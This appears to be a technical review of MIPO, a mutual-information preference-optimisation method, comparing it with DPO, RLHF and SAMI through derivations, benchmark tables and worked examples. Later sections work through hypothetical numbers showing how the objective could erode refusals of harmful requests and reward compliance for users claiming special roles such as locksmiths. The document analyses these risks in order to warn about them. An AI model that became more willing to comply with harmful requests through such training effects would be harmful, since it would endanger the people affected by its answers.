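They trained with $\beta = 0.1$, batches of four pairs and usually one pass through the data. On their smallest real-user dataset, that comes to about 1,640 updates, compared with six for SAMI on Mistral 7B.

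### Why the implicit reward is pointwise mutual information

$p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of a response $y$, averaged over all prompts. Nobody can compute it for free text, but MIPO only needs samples from it, which are easy to get by drawing a random prompt and having the model answer it. A response produced this way is an exact draw from the average distribution, although Nam and colleagues call this procedure a one-sample approximation.

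Now take a prompt $x$ and two texts, $a$ and $b$. One is the chosen response and the other is the rejected one, but you don't know which. Text $a$ is the chosen one if the model wrote $a$ for this prompt and $b$ for a random prompt. The probability of that, compared with the reverse, is

$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(b) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

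Dividing the top and bottom by $p_{\text{ref}}(a)\,p_{\text{ref}}(b)$ leaves only ratios of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the response, so

$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{pmi}(x,a) - \mathrm{pmi}(x,b)\big), \qquad \mathrm{pmi}(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

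This is the Bradley–Terry model with pointwise mutual information as the reward. Van den Oord and colleagues made the same argument for one true sample among any number of candidates and found that the optimal score does not depend on how many candidates there are.

DPO predicts that $a$ is the chosen response with probability $\sigma(u_\theta(x,a) - u_\theta(x,b))$, where $u_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. That happens when $u_\theta$ equals the pointwise mutual information plus some amount that depends only on the prompt:

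$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels within each pair. By the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, the same model also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

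Nam and colleagues leave out the $\beta$ in front of the penalty in their formula. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the penalty's actual weight is a tenth of what the formula shows.

The reward favours specific answers, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference model gives a detailed answer 30% of the time on the matching prompt and 0.3% of the time across all prompts, and gives a vague reply 20% of the time on every prompt. The detailed answer has a pointwise mutual information of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, and the vague one has zero. In the training data for this prompt, pairs in which the detailed answer is chosen over the vague one are 100 times as common as the reverse. The vague reply is chosen and rejected equally often, so on average it gains nothing over a typical random answer.

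The derivation gives the optimum for unlimited data, and real training sets are far too small to reach it. If two texts differ by 10 nats, the less likely labelling occurs about once in 22,000 pairs, more than any of the personalisation datasets contain. A difference of 100 nats would produce the same labels. Most pairs of long answers to unrelated prompts are probably this easy to tell apart. The model can learn from them which answer has more pointwise mutual information but not how much more, so the learning rate and the number of updates largely determine how far the model moves.

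### Adding the user's context

For personalisation, MIPO keeps the prompt the same and changes what the model knows about the user. Take again the mathematician and the 7th grader who both ask about random variables. For the mathematician, the chosen response is what the model writes when it sees both the prompt and the statement "I have a math PhD". The rejected response answers the same prompt without that information. The same derivation then gives the reward

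$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $c$ is the user's context and $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ averages over users who might ask this question. Its average over the reference model's own responses is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;C\mid X)$, which is also what SAMI tries to raise.

Suppose the two users are equally common. For the mathematician, the model formally defines a random variable as a function on a sample space 40% of the time and gives a textbook paragraph 60% of the time. For the 7th grader, it gives an explanation with dice 40% of the time and the same textbook paragraph 60% of the time. The formal definition makes up 20% of all answers, so its reward for the mathematician is $\ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69$ nats. The textbook paragraph gets zero reward for both users. Staying on the topic of random variables adds nothing to the reward, because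 every answer to this prompt does so.

### Three sources of rejected answers

Nam and colleagues tried three ways of producing the rejected response, and each makes a different assumption about what stands in for the average.

With a *missing context*, the model answers the prompt with no information about the user. This assumes that its default answer resembles the average of its answers to all users, which is doubtful because a model without that information may write in a style it would use for none of them. The optimal reward then combines the intended pointwise mutual information with a term that favours anything the model does more often when it has information about any user, such as giving longer answers or mentioning the user's preferences.

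With a *random context*, the model answers the same prompt for a different user. This gives the right average if contexts and prompts are independent. A preference for short responses could accompany any question, but a preference for warm climates only makes sense with a question on a topic like travel. When contexts and prompts are related, Nam and colleagues recommend drawing from the contexts that suit the prompt.

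*Reshuffling* reuses the chosen responses, dealing them out to other prompts as rejected ones. It needs no extra text. For the general version of MIPO it is as valid as answering a fresh random prompt, since both give samples from $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. For personalisation it changes the objective, because the rejected answer now differs in topic as well as in its intended user:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

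The first term on the right is about the topic and the second is about the user. A model can tell most of these pairs apart by topic alone, so training on them does little to make it use information about the user.

### Earlier contrasts across prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already compared answers across prompts in *Relative Preference Optimization*. They started from ordinary human preference labels and compared every preferred response in a training batch with every dispreferred one, including those for other prompts. They used a separate model to measure how similar the prompts were, and gave more weight to comparisons between similar prompts.

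In tests of relative preference optimisation, Mistral 7B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The model trained with DPO won 72.3% of these comparisons. Adding all the comparisons across prompts to the training with equal weight lowered the win rate to 68.4%, while weighting them by how similar the prompts were raised it to 78.5%. Unrelated prompts therefore hurt relative preference optimisation, whereas the general version of MIPO relies on them.

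The likely reason is that the two methods score the rejected answer differently. Relative preference optimisation scores each response under its own prompt. Comparing a good answer about Peru with a bad answer about eggs then doesn't measure whether either text fits its question, and the normalising terms $Z(x)$ of the two prompts no longer cancel. Yin and colleagues treat those terms as equal, which is more plausible when the prompts are similar. MIPO scores both texts under the same prompt, so the terms cancel and the model learns from the mismatch between that prompt and the rejected answer.

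Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) built a closer precursor to the random-context version in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They took about 66,000 user instructions and wrote three system messages, or standing instructions about how the model should behave, for each. Each message described different preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer to suit it. For each training pair, they chose the answer written for one message and rejected an answer written for another message with the same user instruction. MIPO builds the same kind of pair, but uses answers from the model being trained instead of a stronger model.

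### The personalisation datasets

Lee and colleagues also built Multifaceted Bench, one of the three datasets in MIPO's personalisation tests. It has 921 cases based on 315 instructions, with preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Human annotators removed substandard cases. Nam and colleagues rewrote the preferences as things a user might say and split each case into four, with one preference each. They used 3,600 of the resulting cases for training and 84 for testing.

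PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants pick their own topics but steered many conversations towards personal values or controversies. Participants rated up to four replies to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the preferred replies that MIPO was later compared with were short answers from 2023. MIPO's split of PRISM has 7,294 training prompts and 194 test prompts.

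Community Alignment is a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its creators, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), worried in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people can't express a preference for a kind of answer they are never offered. On everyday prompts, only 15% of ordinary four-response samples included an answer reflecting traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised this to 60%, so they built the dataset this way. MIPO has a similar weakness, because if a model's answers barely change with the context, the chosen and rejected responses are too alike for the model to learn much from them. MIPO's split has 6,564 training prompts and 200 test prompts.

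For both real-user datasets, Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o infer people's preferences from the responses they had chosen and rejected, then used its written summary as the user's context. Human preference labels therefore enter MIPO's personalisation training on these datasets as text in the prompt. PRISM participants had also described in their own words how they wanted an AI to behave, but the researchers did not use those descriptions as context.

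A larger model from the same family as the trained model scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it addressed the user's preferences. The win rate is the share of responses that scored at least as well as a comparison answer, so a tie counts as a win. The comparison answers were the users' preferred responses for PRISM and Community Alignment, and GPT-4o's answers for Multifaceted Bench. A 93% win rate on Multifaceted Bench therefore doesn't mean a small model usually beat GPT-4o. The Llama and Qwen models had different judges, so their scores aren't comparable.

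Automated judges may rank methods correctly but still misjudge what individual people want. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants to try personalised models and used GPT-4o to simulate the same people. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models but matched individual judgements poorly. Among the real participants, fine-tuning on preferences beat personalised prompting, but tailoring the training to each person added little over pooling everyone's preferences.

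### Personalisation results by model size

The main baseline is personalised prompting, in which the untrained model is given the same preferences and an instruction to follow them. Nam and colleagues also adapted SAMI's loss. Their version, which they call InfoNCE, compares each response under two contexts. It drops SAMI's comparison between responses and, unlike MIPO, has no reference model. The table gives win rates in percent on Community Alignment, PRISM and Multifaceted Bench, in that order. The MIPO scores for the smallest and largest Qwen models come from the revised paper, and the rest come from the March preprint.

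| Model | Personalised prompting | SAMI-style InfoNCE | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.0 / 72.2 / 79.8 | 89.5 / 80.9 / 91.7 | 93.7 / 80.9 / 93.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.0 / 76.8 / 83.3 | 83.7 / 80.6 / 93.7 | 90.3 / 81.6 / 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.5 / 39.2 / 39.3 | 58.8 / 57.9 / 59.5 | 78.8 / 60.3 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.0 / 49.5 / 63.1 | 70.0 / 51.9 / 73.0 | 80.3 / 59.8 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.5 / 58.3 / 70.2 | 82.5 / 58.3 / 72.6 | 81.5 / 58.8 / 73.8 |

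MIPO improved on prompting in every case, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Averaged over the datasets, Qwen2.5 gained 24 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9 at 3 billion and 2 at 7 billion. The 7B model's gains of 3.0, 0.5 and 3.6 points amount to six more wins out of 200, one out of 194 and three out of 84. These gains come from a single training run, so they could easily be due to chance.

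The PRISM score of 60.3 for Qwen2.5 1.5B may also be too high. The March preprint's main table gave 56.5. In the preprint's separate comparison of rejected answers, the 1.5B and 3B models had identical PRISM means and standard deviations, to two decimal places, for both missing and random contexts, which looks like a copying error. One of those means was 60.31. If the newer score comes from that comparison, the true gain may be a few points smaller, though still large.

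The SAMI-style loss beat prompting on average at every model size, which suggests that contrasting contexts helps under more than one loss function. MIPO clearly outperformed the SAMI-style loss on the two smaller Qwen models, but its advantage on the 7B model was negligible.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a frozen copy of the model scored the model's answers for personalisation, showed nearly the opposite pattern. With Qwen2.5 7B, it beat MIPO on PRISM (63.4) and Multifaceted Bench (76.2), and adding a mutual information reward raised the scores to 64.4 and 78.6. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it reduced the PRISM win rate from 39% to 14%. The 1.5B model scored the response that a PRISM user preferred strictly higher than the rejected one only 42.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the 7B model. MIPO's labels don't depend on the model's scores, so it is most useful where those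 scores are unreliable. Yang and colleagues' experiments with contrasting prompts also suggested this.

In a test at 70 billion parameters, four judge models compared responses directly, seeing each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position. They chose MIPO's responses between 54% and 62% of the time, a modest gain over the 50% that would mean no difference. This suggests that larger models still benefit.

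The choice of rejected answer mattered too. These are average win rates over the three datasets, calculated from the March preprint:

| Model | Prompting | Reshuffled | Random context | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

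Reshuffling did worst for every model, as expected if most reshuffled pairs can be recognized by topic alone. Missing contexts did best or tied for best, even though that method relies on the most doubtful assumption. One plausible explanation is that small models often ignore the user's context altogether, and comparing answers written with and without it corrects that directly.

The sample responses show the benefit and a possible side effect. In one, a user who likes answers that consider dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health asks why a speaker in a dialogue decided to join a colleague for lunch. The untrained Llama 3B misreads the question and talks about the coffee shop. The trained model explains the decision under the headings "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes", "Health-Related Matters" and "Social Interaction". Only the last gives much of a reason for joining a colleague.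 The other three repeat the user's own wording, much as SAMI's model repeated its constitution.

### Mathematics and multiple-choice questions

For tasks with no user context, Nam and colleagues used the general version, in which the rejected response answers a different question. The training used questions from the benchmarks' training sets without their answers. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school mathematics problems, and the two ARC sets contain school science questions with multiple-choice answers. The scores are percentages correct:

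| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 22.0 | 51.7 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MIPO | 29.5 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 39.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 93.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MIPO | 93.0 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 92.2 |

The 1B model improved on all four benchmarks. This is surprising because the method never checks whether an answer is correct, so a wrong solution to the right problem still counts as a chosen response. The model may already have some of the required ability but answer some questions wrong because it doesn't use their details. The 7B model had little room to improve, and its whole gain came from 11 more correct answers among the 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The three models between these sizes gained 1.2 to 2.6 points on average.

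The comparison between MIPO and reinforcement learning on verified answers changed between versions of the paper. In the March preprint, Llama 1B trained with reinforcement learning collapsed to 10.7% on GSM8K and averaged 41.1 over four benchmarks. In the revised paper, it averaged 47.6 on the same benchmarks, ahead of MIPO's 45.3, so MIPO no longer leads at 1B, where its gain was largest. The revised paper also reports that reinforcement learning left Qwen2.5 7B at 90.4, slightly below where it started.

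The baseline in the March experiments also wasn't strong. Usually, a program checks whether the final answer is right, but in these experiments a language model was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. A small grader can make mistakes even when it has the correct answer, so a narrow win over this baseline is weak evidence of how MIPO compares with exact checking.

As the theory predicts, fresh answers to random prompts worked about as well here as reshuffled answers. The two methods' averages were within a point of each other for the three models tested that were larger than Llama 1B.

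### Output diversity

Preference training often makes a model's outputs more alike. Nam and colleagues checked for this with self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses in a set overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. MIPO lowered the average score across the three personalisation datasets for all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen2.5 1.5B but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for the 7B model. The score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

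They attribute this to the $-\log p(y)$ part of the reward, which penalises responses that are common across prompts. The largest drops were on Multifaceted Bench, where the same instruction appears with different preferences. A model that ignores those preferences will repeat itself, so some of the added variety is probably better personalisation.

Variety across users also differs from the variety one user would see by asking the same question again. Mutual information is $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, so a model can raise it by varying its answers more between prompts and less within each one. The multiple-choice results show some sign of less variety within prompts, since after training the models spread less probability over the alternatives when they answered correctly.

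## What does a mutual information objective reward that a preference objective does not?

RLHF and MIPO penalise a model in the same way for moving away from the reference model, so the difference between them lies in the reward. Nam and colleagues stop at the reward and don't write out the model that would be optimal for it. It follows from the RLHF solution if you put pointwise mutual information in place of $r(x,y)$:

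$$\pi^*_{\text{preference}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$$\pi^*_{\text{information}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The multiplier in the second formula is a ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. The ratio is the response's probability given this prompt divided by its average probability across all prompts, with both probabilities taken from the reference model.

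### How much a β of 0.1 would sharpen the model

MIPO uses $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value for DPO, so the exponent is 10. An answer twice as likely on this prompt as on average has its weight multiplied by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and one three times as likely has its weight multiplied by 59,049.

Real differences can be much larger than this. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computes how much the prompt raises the log probability of a response, using 10,000 prompt–response pairs from each of two instruction datasets. It approximates the response's average probability with its probability after an empty prompt. For the eight models listed, the mean increase was between 38 and 112 nats per response. Two sensible answers to the same prompt will differ by much less, but even a 2-nat difference would change their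 relative odds by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

RLHF with the same $\beta$ is also sharp, since a reward gap of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 22,026, but disagreement between judges keeps reward gaps small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even 95% agreement implies a gap of only 2.9. MIPO's labels have no such disagreement to limit the gaps, because an answer to the right prompt is almost always easy to tell from an answer to the wrong one.

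At its optimum, MIPO would produce a model that nearly always gives the answer with the highest pointwise mutual information. But training ends well before that point because it uses a low learning rate and only one to three passes through the data.

### Three answers to one prompt

Take an invented prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives a generic answer 60% of the time, a correct specific answer 30% of the time and a wrong specific answer 10% of the time. The generic answer is just as common on other prompts, while the specific answers are half as common on average as they are here. For the preference objective, suppose the generic answer has a reward of 0, the correct one 1 and the wrong one −1. The two formulas then give these probabilities:

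| | Generic | Correct, specific | Wrong, specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Information, $\beta = 1$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Preference, $\beta = 1$ | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Information, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Preference, $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

(The averages over all prompts add up to 0.80 because the other 20% consists of specific answers to other prompts.)

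Both objectives make the generic answer less common. The preference objective also distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one, whereas the information objective multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so the correct answer stays three times as common as the wrong one at every value of $\beta$.

The information objective still raises accuracy here, from 30% to 75% at $\beta = 0.1$, even though it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right more often than wrong gains accuracy when it stops giving vague or off-topic answers. This may partly explain why MIPO improved small models' scores in school mathematics.

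The same process makes things worse when the model is usually wrong. If the two specific answers were swapped, so that the correct one started at 10% and the wrong one at 30%, the model would be wrong 75% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Its score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers would still rise from 10% to 25%. But if correct answers scored 1, wrong answers −1 and generic answers 0, its average score would fall from −0.2 to −0.5.

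The two specific answers rise by the same factor only because each is twice as common here as elsewhere. If the wrong answer were more unusual, with an average probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would be ten times as likely here as elsewhere. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities would then become 0.27 for the generic answer, 0.27 for the correct one and 0.45 for the wrong one. All else being equal, the information objective favours 7,431 over 12 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, because far fewer problems have that answer. Invented names, dates and citations could be favoured for the same reason, since they rarely appear in answers to other prompts.

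A preference objective only does better if the labels distinguish correct answers from mistaken ones. A judge who likes specific answers but can't spot the mistake would give the correct and the mistaken specific answers the same reward, and their ratio would stay at three to one. With a reward of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for each specific answer and 0 for the generic one, the preference solution is identical to the information solution in the table. In this example, MIPO therefore gives the same result as preference learning with a judge who checks whether an answer is specific but not whether it is true.

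Results from one Llama-based model suggest that ordinary preference training has no consistent effect on the link between prompts and responses. Oyama and colleagues report the prompt's mean contribution to the log probability of a response before and after DPO. It rose by 2.4 nats on one dataset and fell by 7.2 on the other. People or other models had written these responses, so the figures don't show how the model's own answers changed. Oyama and colleagues also caution that a strong association between prompt and response doesn't make the response appropriate.

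### The same reweighting without training

Developers can get nearly the same effect when the model generates text. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a technique from image generation that runs a model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. It samples from

$$\hat p(y\mid x) \propto \frac{p(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}{p(y)^{\gamma-1}}$$

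With $\gamma = 1 + 1/\beta$, this has the same form as the information solution, a connection that neither Sanchez and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues make. The match is approximate, because guidance reweights one token at a time and uses the model's probabilities without the prompt instead of an average over prompts. It still helps interpret the exponents. A $\beta$ of 1 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 2, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 to a $\gamma$ of 11.

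Sanchez and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks at $\gamma = 1.5$, which corresponds to a much milder $\beta$ of 2. LLaMA 7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA, which tests trivia recalled from memory, and the three larger LLaMA models also got worse there. This is consistent with the reweighting helping a model use its prompt without adding knowledge, although scores on other benchmarks that draw on knowledge did improve. On mathematics problems with written reasoning, mild guidance raised accuracy but strong guidance lowered it, even though the model still produced answers in the right format.

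In one published example, the model is told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Without guidance, it ignores the instruction and gives a plain summary, while with guidance at $\gamma = 5$ it begins "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" The guided response follows the instruction better, but whether it is a better answer depends on whether the instruction was sensible.

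High exponents also favour very unlikely text. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth answer, which the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries on this prompt and once in 10,000 on average. At $\beta = 0.1$, its weight would grow by a factor of $10^{10}$, and it would become almost the only answer the model gives. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) addresses this problem in guidance with a plausibility threshold, which excludes any token that has a low probability under the normal prompt, however strongly the token indicates that prompt. MIPO has no such threshold. Its penalty for moving away from the reference model does count against rare answers, but is weak at $\beta = 0.1$.

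The dialogue work of the 2010s ran into this too. The likeliest answer under the information solution is the one that maximises $\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda\log p(y)$ with $\lambda = 1/(1+\beta)$, which is the formula that Li and colleagues used against "I don't know". They also rewrote it with Bayes' rule as

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\log p(x\mid y)$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 0.91, so 9% of the weight goes to how likely the answer is and 91% to how easily you could guess the prompt from it. Li and colleagues expected any $\lambda$ below 1 to keep replies grammatical, but some ungrammatical replies still scored highest.

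### Following principles backwards

Mutual information measures how much a response reveals about the principle the model was given, whether or not the response follows it. A model that answers harmfully under the harmless principle and harmlessly under its opposite therefore scores as high as a model that follows both principles. A preference objective scores the two models differently because its labels specify which responses are preferred.

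The objective doesn't determine which answers go with which principle, so that association has to come from the starting model. Suppose the model gives a harmless answer 55% of the time under the harmless principle and 45% of the time under its opposite. If both principles are equally common, each kind of answer has an average probability of 50%. The information solution raises the harmless answer's share under the harmless principle to 60% at $\beta = 1$ and to 90% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model has the association backwards and gives the harmless answer only 45% of the time under the harmless principle, that share falls to 10% at $\beta = 0.1$, and if it starts at exactly 50%, it doesn't change. SAMI has a different loss, but it also treats whatever the model wrote under a principle as the right example of following it.

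Training on preference labels can reverse which answer the starting model favors. With a reward of 1 for the harmless answer and 0 for the harmful one, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the model's probability of giving the harmless answer from 45% to more than 99.9%.

Fränken and colleagues assume that a pretrained model already connects a principle, at least weakly, with the behaviour it describes. They have good grounds for this, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing has mostly seen the word "harmless" used in its ordinary sense. They also cite earlier work in which a pretrained model matched instruction-tuned models without further training when its prompt included behavioural principles and a few examples. SAMI's win rates are further evidence, since GPT-4 would have preferred the untrained model if training had strengthened a reversed association.

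This reply is convincing for familiar principles such as harmlessness or conciseness, but weaker for specialised rules that the model has rarely seen applied and for small models that don't reliably understand a negated instruction. When Govande tried to run SAMI on a pretrained Llama model's own responses, the connection was too weak to use even for ordinary tasks.

A connection that is correct on average can also be wrong on particular prompts. Suppose the starting model follows a principle 60% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 40% of the time on the rest, which is 56% overall. At $\beta = 0.1$, the information solution would raise overall compliance to 79%, but compliance on the last fifth would fall from 40% to about 1%. Real training may reduce this drop, because a network that learns the right behaviour on most prompts may carry it over to the others. An average win rate wouldn't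 show whether the drop had happened, so tests of these methods should also report the prompts on which the trained model follows its principles less often than before.

Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could also help train models to follow harmful principles, and they kept their responses to the dialogue queries out of their public code repository to prevent misuse. They argue that the ability to follow principles is more likely to help, because developers could use system messages to make models more resistant to misuse. This argument is reasonable when a company serves a model through its own website and controls the system message, but it doesn't work for a model that anyone can download and prompt freely.

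### Where information about human values enters

All these methods need information about what people want. In RLHF and DPO, much of it comes from the labels, which can include judgements that are hard to put into words. Pretraining matters too, since the model must already be able to produce the better answer.

In SAMI, a language model writes a few sentences of principles on qualities that people ask for, such as harmlessness. These principles are easy to inspect, but most of what determines the trained model's behaviour comes from pretraining. For example, the harmlessness principle doesn't list which requests are harmful, so the trained model relies on its pretraining text to decide, including any mistakes and prejudices about harm in that text.

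MIPO's personalised version draws information from the user's context. Its general version uses only prompts and the reference model, so any information about human values must already be in the reference model. Nam and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, whose developers had trained them to give helpful answers. MIPO's gains without labels therefore build on earlier supervision, and a raw pretrained model might not gain as much.

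The source of this information also determines how a developer can fix a mistake. If a model trained on preferences gives bad medical advice, its developer can collect labels on medical questions. With SAMI, the developer can add a more specific principle and hope that the model applies it as intended. With general MIPO, the developer can only change the prompts or the starting model. Adding a judge's score to the information reward, which Nam and colleagues tested for personalisation, provides another way to make corrections, but it requires the judge that MIPO was designed to avoid.

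### Effects on diversity

Preference training has a reputation for making models repetitive. An early and much-cited source for this is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites it as evidence that models write more uniform summaries after such training, and cites later papers that found the same effect in reasoning and open-ended writing.

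Newer results suggest that the preference objective itself is responsible for less of the loss of diversity. The 2026 paper followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released versions from every stage of training, and measured diversity in 13 models on 15 tasks. The same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used earlier. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that supervised fine-tuning on example answers often narrows the range of meanings a model expresses, because the examples are much less varied than the pretraining text. Comparing diversity between a preference-trained model and an information-trained one is therefore informative only if both start from the same model and use similar data.

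In theory, RLHF preserves the relative frequencies of answers that have equal rewards, while the information objective preserves those of answers that have equal pointwise mutual information. In the three-answer example, the entropy of the answers starts at 0.90 nats. At $\beta = 1$, the information objective raises it to 1.00 and RLHF lowers it to 0.78. At $\beta = 0.1$, the information objective lowers it to 0.57 and RLHF lowers it to about 0.001. The information objective keeps more variety in this example, but some of that variety comes from the wrong answer.

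The formulas leave out how training on one prompt affects the model's answers to others. If every answer to a question has the same reward, the RLHF solution leaves the model's answers to it unchanged. But *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with answers checked for correctness, and found that trained models gave fewer distinct answers than the original model even to questions they had never solved, apparently because narrowing their answers to solved questions carried over to the rest. Training on a mutual information objective could have similar side effects.

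Responses can also vary in wording without being informative. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the example of a system that varies between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". These replies contain nothing about the question, but they would score as diverse on Self-BLEU, the overlap measure on which MIPO did well. The information objective gives them little reward if they are equally common after every question. A preference objective could reward or penalize them, depending on whether the judges mind such replies.

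### When the generic answer is right

Penalising generic answers is useful when a model gives them in place of specific ones, but some generic answers are correct. "I don't know" is the right reply to any question the model can't answer, and "call an ambulance" is the right advice in many different emergencies. Information objectives penalise such replies because, as *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains, the question is hard to guess from them. Preference labels can reward a sentence on one prompt and penalise it on another, but an information objective can do so only if the starting model already uses the sentence more often on the prompts where it is correct.

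Refusals are a more serious case. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time with a stock phrase, and gives that phrase on 5% of all prompts. The refusal is then 18 times as likely on this prompt as on average, so its reward is positive. The other 10% of the time, the model complies by giving detailed instructions. If this is one of 10,000 equally common prompts and no other prompt leads to those instructions, they are 10,000 times as likely on this prompt as on average. The information solution at $\beta = 1$ would raise the model's compliance rate on this prompt from 10% to 98%.

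Refusals that mention the request score much higher. Suppose a third of the refusals are specific, for example declining to explain how to pick a lock and suggesting a locksmith, and that these too appear only on this prompt. At $\beta = 1$, the model would then give a specific refusal 75% of the time, comply 25% of the time, which is still more often than before, and almost never use the stock phrase. These numbers are hypothetical, and real training wouldn't go this far. But Nam and colleagues don't report separate results for harmful requests, so anyone using the general version of MIPO on a deployed model should measure refusals before and after.

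The danger is smaller when the context tells the model to refuse. If a model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time under a harmless constitution and 10% of the time under the opposite one, an average of 35%, then refusing is a sign of the harmless constitution. At $\beta = 1$, the refusal rate rises to 81% under the harmless constitution and falls to 2% under the opposite one. The increase is consistent with SAMI's results, where training made the model more cautious about picking locks.

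Personalisation causes a related problem for rules that should apply to everybody. If a model refuses a request equally often whoever is asking, the user's context and the refusal share no information, and refusing has zero reward. If it occasionally complies for users who say they are locksmiths, complying has a positive reward for those users, and training makes it more common. The developer may want that for locksmiths, but not for requests the model should refuse whatever users say about themselves. Leaving such requests out of the training prompts would avoid directly rewarding these exceptions, though the model could still learn from other prompts to give more weight to what users claim.

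## Is standard preference learning already a form of mutual information maximisation?

Two groups argue that RLHF and DPO already maximise mutual information. Xiao and colleagues derive the DPO loss from InfoNCE, using the mutual information between a response and its preference label. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, derive both RLHF and DPO from a different bound on the mutual information between the model being trained and a model that writes the chosen responses. The ICML website has a nearly identical abstract under the title *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*.

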